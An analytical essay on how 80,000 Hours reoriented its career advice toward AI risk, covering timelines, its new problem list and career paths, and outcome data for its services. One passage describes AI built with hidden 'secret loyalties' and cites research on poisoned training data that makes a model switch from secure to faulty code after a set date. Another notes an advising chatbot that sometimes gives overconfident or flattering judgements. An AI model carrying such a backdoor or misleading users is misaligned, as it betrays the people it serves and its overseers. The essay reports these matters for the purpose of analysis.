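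By October 2026, Todd's own estimates ranked the two periods in the opposite order. He put the chance of AI having transformative effects in the next few years at about 40%, and the chance of this happening later but before 2036 at another 30%. He said these numbers could easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Given that range, nobody can say with confidence which five-year period is more likely, so "within the next decade" was the safer wording.

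### Progress and forecasts in 2026

AI has improved faster than Todd expected in the areas where it was already strong. In August 2025 he forecast that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 they had solved nearly all of it. OpenAI's best internal model solved more than 100 open mathematics problems that month, and in October AI solved hundreds of the field's most important ones.

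METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time doubled every seven months until 2024, and has doubled every four months since. By September 2026 it had passed 16 hours, beyond what METR's tasks could measure properly. At 80% reliability, the limit was about three hours. A working month is about 170 hours, nearly six doublings from three hours, so on the current trend models would complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability in about August 2028.

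Wiblin gives several reasons not to read too much into this. The tasks are mostly clearly specified programming, which is probably what AI does best. Of the tasks that a model completes half the time on average, it always completes about a third and never completes another third, so an employer couldn't get them all done by letting it keep trying. METR also compares AI with people who have never seen the code before, and someone who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time on some tasks.

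That last problem matters less than it seems, because a tenfold difference is about 3.3 doublings, which would delay a given result by just over a year at the present rate. The limitation to clear tasks is more serious, because nobody knows how long the same progress will take in messier work. Wiblin discusses experiments in which AI still struggles to manage a real shop and café, which involves dealing with staff, suppliers and official paperwork.

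Revenue is harder to dismiss, since companies don't usually pay for something useless. By autumn 2026 the leading AI companies were earning a combined $100 billion or so a year, and the total had more than tripled each year. Four more years of that growth would bring the total to around $10 trillion, and Todd thinks AI that generated that much revenue would be close to AGI. But this growth can't continue for long. In July Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic kept growing as it had in recent months, its revenue would equal world output in early 2028.

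Published forecasts differ by more than thirty years, partly because they date from different years and concern different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* | AI that beats experts at almost all cognitive tasks | About 2028 to 2033 |
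| Todd, October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | 40% in the next few years, 70% before 2036 |
| Domain experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | An advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities | 2046 |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | 2060 |

Anthropic's predicted date for AGI, early 2027, is close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explained what the prediction would mean in practice and was sceptical of it. AI now does work in mathematics that would make a human famous, but Todd wrote in October that it still couldn't do most jobs.

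The last two rows come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which a commenter under Bowerman's post cited as a reason to doubt that AI would transform the world soon. Fenwick replied that a lot had happened since 2022, and that only about 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) had taken part. The Metaculus forecast, which he believed used the same definition of AGI, had moved from the late 2050s in March 2022 to 2030 three years later.

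He was right that the tournament's dates are old, but this doesn't show that superforecasters would now agree with 80,000 Hours. His comparison also relies on the Metaculus question that Bowerman had called a mediocre proxy.

Even if the tournament's dates are right, AGI will arrive during the careers of many people 80,000 Hours advises. A reader who is 22 in 2026 will be 42 in 2046 and 56 in 2060. That reader could still sensibly work on AI, but would have plenty of time to do a doctorate first.

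## What changed in the advice and services after the decision

The problem list was the first part of the advice to change much. 80,000 Hours published a new version in June 2025 with far more about AI. "Risks from artificial intelligence" had headed the list since 2016, but its profile mainly covered AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. The staff still thought this problem was very pressing, but they now also worried about what people might do with AI systems that obey them.

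### The new problem list

The most prominent addition was AI-enabled power grabs, which ranked near the top. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd explains how AI could make dictatorship easier. Dictators today need many soldiers to stay loyal, but if AI controlled most of the military, one person could command it alone.

The makers of an AI system could also give it "secret loyalties", so that it appears to serve the public but actually serves them. Researchers have shown that tampered training data can make a model write secure code until a certain date and faulty code afterwards. In theory, a similar method could make a government's AI start working against that government on a chosen day.

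80,000 Hours later widened this entry and renamed it "extreme power concentration". *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* adds two routes that don't require a coup. A few people might become rich enough to distort what governments do, or the public might lose the ability to understand events and act together.

The staff weren't sure how likely power grabs were, but thought they might be even more important for people to consider than AI takeover, partly because so few were working on them. Todd counts about 1,000 people researching how to control and align AI, and only tens working directly on the concentration of power. If there are 30 of them, an extra person would have about 33 times as much impact there as in control and alignment under the 2016 formula, provided that the two problems are equally big and solvable. Nobody has shown that they are, and 80,000 Hours warned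 that power grabs might look less pressing once more people had studied them.

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone trying to seize power. If one army let AI make its decisions, it would act much faster than armies that wait for human approval, and the others would have to copy it or risk losing. Companies face similar pressure, and people could end up with little influence over an economy that no longer needs their work. Todd compares this to countries funded by oil, which typically treat their citizens worse than countries funded by income tax. He thinks nobody has yet proposed a convincing way to prevent it.

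Another new worry is the moral status of digital minds. Scientists can't explain how consciousness arises in humans, so they can't rule it out in a sufficiently capable AI. If such systems have experiences, treating them as tools might amount to slavery. But giving them rights could be dangerous, because they might soon outnumber people and dominate the world. Only a handful of people work on this question.

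The other emerging problems include catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to create new weapons, and "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Space governance is on the list because early decisions about who controls space could have very long-lasting effects. AI-enhanced decision making is really an opportunity, since AI tools might help people make better choices at critical moments.

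The June revision also removed "meta" problems, such as global priorities research and building effective altruism, which had tied for first place in 2014. 80,000 Hours said it had always struggled to rank work that helps people solve other problems against the problems themselves. It still recommends this work, but as a career rather than a problem. The new arrangement is clearer and avoids the awkwardness of 80,000 Hours giving its own line of work a top ranking.

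By November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed seven core problems in this order:

1. Loss of control over AI
2. Extreme power concentration
3. Engineered pandemics
4. Great power conflict, which now includes nuclear weapons
5. Factory farming
6. Global health
7. Climate change

Todd describes the top three as nearly tied. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours defined its own focus more narrowly, as existential-scale problems that come from advanced AI. For pandemics, this means focusing on the biological risks that AI makes worse.

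80,000 Hours has explained how its ranking would change without several contested views it depends on. Factory farming and global health move up for a reader who doubts that AGI will soon transform the world, gives no special weight to existential risks or future generations, and prefers projects with more certain results. If that reader also gives no weight to animals, global health might come first. But a reader who cares only about people alive today, and expects transformative AGI as early as 2030, could plausibly still put AI and pandemics first.

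80,000 Hours bases its ranking mainly on the work and advice of people in effective altruism, AI and existential risk. It names two groups as examples, and neither is very independent of it. Coefficient Giving is its largest funder, and Forethought is an Oxford group that MacAskill founded to study the effects of AI.

### The new career paths

In 2018, only two of 80,000 Hours' ten priority paths were strictly AI careers. Its November 2026 list has nine, three of which are older paths that it has narrowed to AI.

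| Priority path in 2018 | Closest path in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI policy and strategy | AI governance and policy |
| AI safety technical research | AI safety technical research |
| Grantmaking | Grantmaking for AI safety |
| China specialist | China-related AI safety and governance |
| Global priorities research | Macrostrategy research |
| Work in effective altruist organisations | Effective altruism fieldbuilding |
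| Biorisk strategy and research | Pandemic prevention and biosecurity |
| Operations management | Operations management |
| Earning to give in quantitative trading | Earning to give |
| Decision-making psychology | None |
| None | AI safety fieldbuilding, AI security, AI hardware, AI safety advocacy |
| None | Journalism, founding new organisations, nuclear weapons safety, US electoral politics |

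Fieldbuilding means getting more people to work on a problem. A fieldbuilder who recruits two equally talented people does twice as much good as they would by doing the work themselves. MacAskill made much the same argument for advocacy in 2011. Advocates try to get decision-makers to act on AI risk. People in AI security protect AI systems from attack and models from theft. People on the China path help Chinese companies and others make their AI safe.

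AI hardware specialists use their knowledge of chips to reduce risks and improve policy. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* gives an example of a rule they might work on. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole that let companies use restricted AI chips remotely. Someone who understands data centres could help officials work out how to spot companies that break such a rule.

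Macrostrategy researchers study which threats are biggest, what work will matter most in the coming decades and what a good future would look like. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* argues that this work is worth doing because nobody can have identified every important problem already, and the ranking of the known ones could probably be improved. Of the options 80,000 Hours lists, it is the closest to global priorities research, which is no longer on the problem list.

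The order of the careers has changed too. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours still ranked its top paths by expected impact, with AI governance first, technical safety research second, grantmaking seventh and recruiting others to work on pressing problems eighth. By June 2026, its *Top career paths* instead marked six careers as "key bottlenecks": AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance.

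Technical safety research was not one of the six. It may still do as much good per person as before, because work can rank highly without being a bottleneck. But the staff apparently think the field now has a greater shortage of people who can recruit, fund and manage researchers. This fits Hilton's complaint in 2022 that newcomers had too few senior people to learn from.

### Skills and timing

If AI will soon do much of the work that people now train for, readers need to reconsider what to learn and how long to spend learning it. Todd thinks there is a fair chance that by 2035 companies will have "digital workers" that can build an app, run a sales campaign or design an experiment with little help. A student who spends ten years mastering one of these tasks might finish just as AI becomes able to do it cheaply.

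80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide has two new chapters on AI, one about the job market, and the organisation has a separate article called *How not to lose your job to AI*. Its advice for particular careers favours skills other than technical brilliance. People in technical governance need a quantitative background, but explaining technical ideas clearly to non-experts often matters more than doing frontier research. In biosecurity, Todd thinks the greatest need is for engineers and people who can build organisations, for example to make and distribute cheaper protective equipment.

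Most of the six bottlenecks similarly involve managing people, persuading them or judging their plans. These tasks are probably harder to hand over to AI than coding, which AI companies already use AI for. 80,000 Hours doesn't give this as its reason for choosing the bottlenecks, and a shortage of managers would be a problem even if AI stopped improving.

80,000 Hours changed its services more than its written advice to favour people who can help soon. It had paused its candidate search in 2021, when early data suggested that the search was less cost-effective than advising. It restarted the search in 2023, partly because it now thought transformative AI might arrive soon and wanted programmes that would have an effect sooner. Its advisers have also begun approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety quickly, instead of waiting for them to apply. The May 2026 strategy notes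 that older people can often contribute earlier, though younger people are more willing to change careers.

80,000 Hours still gives beginners much of its older advice. In September 2025, it advised them on its careers page to focus on building useful skills, and said that people commonly spend years doing this before entering a top path. Like a long doctorate, this is riskier the sooner AGI arrives. For people who already have a skill, Todd recommends looking for a way to apply it to a pressing problem. A great economist shouldn't retrain as a biologist, for example, and can probably find a way to apply economics to AI or pandemics. This advice works whether AGI comes early or late, because it avoids long retraining.

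### Todd's 2026 book

In the new edition of the career guide, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career that Does Good*, Todd describes several ways AI could develop, including one in which it helps improve itself.

In the fastest version, AI becomes good enough to do the work of AI researchers. Todd starts with 10 million digital workers and cites an estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought that they would most likely produce three years of AI progress in one. Each year recently, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of AI models that the same chips can run. Three years of this progress would multiply the workforce by about 27 (3 × 3 × 3), to 270 million. If the number of chips then doubled, as it now does roughly every year, the workforce would reach 540 million a year later.

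The same process could run more slowly, with AI speeding up chip production over 10 to 20 years. AI might also take over only the tasks that people can do remotely, a third of the total, which Epoch AI thinks would still raise economic output by two to ten times. Todd also accepts that AI might become brilliant at mathematics and a few other things but remain so limited elsewhere that growth hardly speeds up.

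He writes that experts give a 40% to 60% chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. They give a 10% chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than humans within two years of AGI. The figure of 270 million workers is more an illustration than a forecast, because it depends on Davidson's estimate and nobody knows how much that many more researchers would speed up research.

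The advice varies less than the scenarios. Todd wants much more research into controlling AI, whether or not the problem is solvable. If it is, the research gives people the best chance of solving it in time, and if it isn't, they will find out sooner and have better grounds for pausing AI development. A fast explosion makes this more urgent, since systems could go from safe to dangerous within a couple of months. Even if researchers learn to control AI, people will still have to stop small groups from using it to seize power, and prevent economic competition from pushing human interests aside.

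80,000 Hours suggests that readers who don't expect an intelligence explosion soon could instead look for even more neglected ways to help animals, such as working on fish or shrimp, which people farm in far greater numbers than chickens or pigs.

The book also claims a smaller advantage for AI than the 2016 ranking, which gave it a thousandfold lead over health. Todd thinks work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as effective as work on one of the best global health programmes. This comparison is fairer than one with all health work, and more useful to someone choosing between two good jobs.

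Todd tells readers that their own list of problems matters more than his. He would rather they took an amazing opportunity on a lower-ranked problem than a mediocre one on AI. His example is Richard, who worked in international development policy and had no special fondness for animals. After learning about factory farming and visiting a slaughterhouse, Richard joined the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. The institute has helped secure £27 million from the British government and €38 million from the German government for these alternatives.

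Another example is Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, who was a mathematics undergraduate heading for finance or a master's degree. 80,000 Hours introduced him to several researchers and helped him find internships. He was sceptical about longtermism, but came to see AGI as a risk to people alive today. Such stories show how the advice can work, but not how often, because they describe some of its greatest successes.

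### Reaching people and changing careers

Audience figures are much easier to collect than evidence that anyone changed jobs. 80,000 Hours published both in its review of 2023 to mid-2025:

| Service | Audience or activity | Evidence about careers |
|---|---|---|
| Advising, 2024 | 9,444 applications, 1,317 calls | Users rated its usefulness 6.03 out of 7 |
| Job board, 2024 | 5,498 vacancies, 961,519 clicks | 142 people known to have found an opportunity |
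| Candidate search, 2023 to mid-2025 | 491 searches | 24 known placements where the search made some difference |
| Podcast, 2024 | 45 interviews, 374,880 hours of listening and watching | None |
| AI in Context, summer 2025 | 5.1 million views of its first long video | None |

Applications for advising rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2024, but calls rose less than fivefold, mainly because 80,000 Hours couldn't hire advisers fast enough. It also raised its standard for accepting people, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. In late 2025 it had four advisers, who planned about 300 calls for the following quarter. A useful call may not lead to a new career, so the calls' high rating is weak evidence of how many people changed careers.

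In September 2026 the organisation opened an AI adviser to everyone, without an application. *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and Cheng, 2026) describes a chatbot that runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable, searches the job board, remembers users' plans and emails them about deadlines. The team tests whether the chatbot gives empty encouragement to people who rightly think a job is beyond them. It still sometimes writes things the team doesn't want, such as overconfident judgements, and Addison advises users to check its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

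The chatbot scored an average of 6.0 out of 7 from 911 responses, almost the same as the human advisers. But the rating request appears only after the chatbot's fourth message, so the average leaves out people who give up before then. The chatbot could still help the thousands of applicants each year who don't get a call.

80,000 Hours' job board had about 6,800 clicks in 2024 for each person known to have found a placement through it. The true number of placements may be up to three times higher, because people often report them late or not at all. *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, has better evidence from a survey of 91 organisations, which identified about 181 more placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates came from the board. Employers received more weak applicants than in 2024, but their median satisfaction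 stayed at 8 out of 10.

These figures show that employers find good people through the board, but not how many of those people would have found the same job, or an equally useful one, without it.

By mid-2025, about one in 20 of 80,000 Hours' candidate searches had led to a known placement where the search made some difference. The evidence is unusually good for 15 cases in the first half of 2025, in which the employer hired someone it hadn't been considering and who hadn't applied in any other way. 80,000 Hours concluded that these jobs would probably have stayed empty without the search, but that is harder to establish because the employers might have hired someone else.

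The team also used AI to cut the human work on each search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. It ran 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, more than twice its previous record. By the end of the year, it had decided that a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones, and went back to putting more human work into each search.

The service may be working. Lucia De Santis reported in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* in August 2026 that it had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. In the latest quarter it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and hiring managers contacted about three times as many of its candidates as usual. Its database held more than 16,000 people, but about half of those who got the jobs had never been in it.

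People spent roughly 375,000 hours on the podcast in 2024. By June 2025 the yearly rate had risen to 560,000 hours, mostly because of video. YouTube accounted for 64% of the time spent on the podcast that month, up from 20% in 2024. The staff warned that this growth might be worth less than growth elsewhere, because YouTube viewers may be less engaged.

Aric Floyd presents the AI in Context video channel, and Chana Messinger runs the video team. The channel's first long video retells *AI 2027* in 34 minutes and got nearly two million views in its first week. Another, about Grok praising Hitler, came out in October 2025 and had passed three million views by early 2026. The team wants to change people's careers, motivate people to act and raise the status of ideas about AI risk, but in September 2025 it hadn't yet decided how to measure its success.

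View counts alone don't show whether the channel works. If one in 10,000 views of the first video eventually leads someone to a useful AI job, that is about 500 people, far more than the job board's known placements in 2024. If the rate is one in a million, it is about five.

80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on paid marketing in two and a half years, mainly on social media advertisements and sponsoring YouTubers, and its newsletter list doubled between 2022 and 2024. In 2025 it analysed the results and found that the advertisements weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. After it cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, newsletter growth slowed and website visits fell. The staff's willingness to reduce the audience was a good sign that they cared about more than its size.

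A commenter on the Forum version of 80,000 Hours' review calculated that the organisation spent $14.90 for each hour people spent on its content in 2022 and $18 in 2024. This doesn't prove that it became less efficient, because the spending also covered advising and candidate searches, which aren't counted in the hours. The cost per useful career change would be more informative, but people would first have to agree on which changes count and how much credit 80,000 Hours deserves for them.

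Outsiders now have less information about the organisation. The staff considered publishing no review for 2023 to mid-2025, then published a short one that they said was more positive than a fuller version would have been. 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* says the organisation has since switched to brief updates every six months. In September 2026, the latest update still covered the end of 2025. This is a loss because the old annual reviews contained many of the admissions of error that make it possible to follow the organisation's earlier history.

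### Advice on other problems

80,000 Hours' services still cover problems other than AI. The job board lists jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but the staff spend less time on them and rely more on outside evaluators, so they may miss newer organisations. According to Addison and colleagues, the AI adviser will help users find a job in animal welfare if they ask for one. If a user asks which problem to work on, it will bring up AI safety.

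However, the research behind the advice is getting older, and 80,000 Hours warns readers that its views on problems unrelated to AI probably won't stay current. For example, it still tends to think that people can often do more good by working on factory farming than on global health, but a breakthrough in either field could change that without the staff noticing.

80,000 Hours refers people interested in a wider set of problems to Probably Good. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, another listing site, takes most of its entries from these two organisations. Someone who wants to work in global health can therefore still find vacancies easily, but will increasingly need Probably Good or a specialist in the field for up-to-date advice on which to take.
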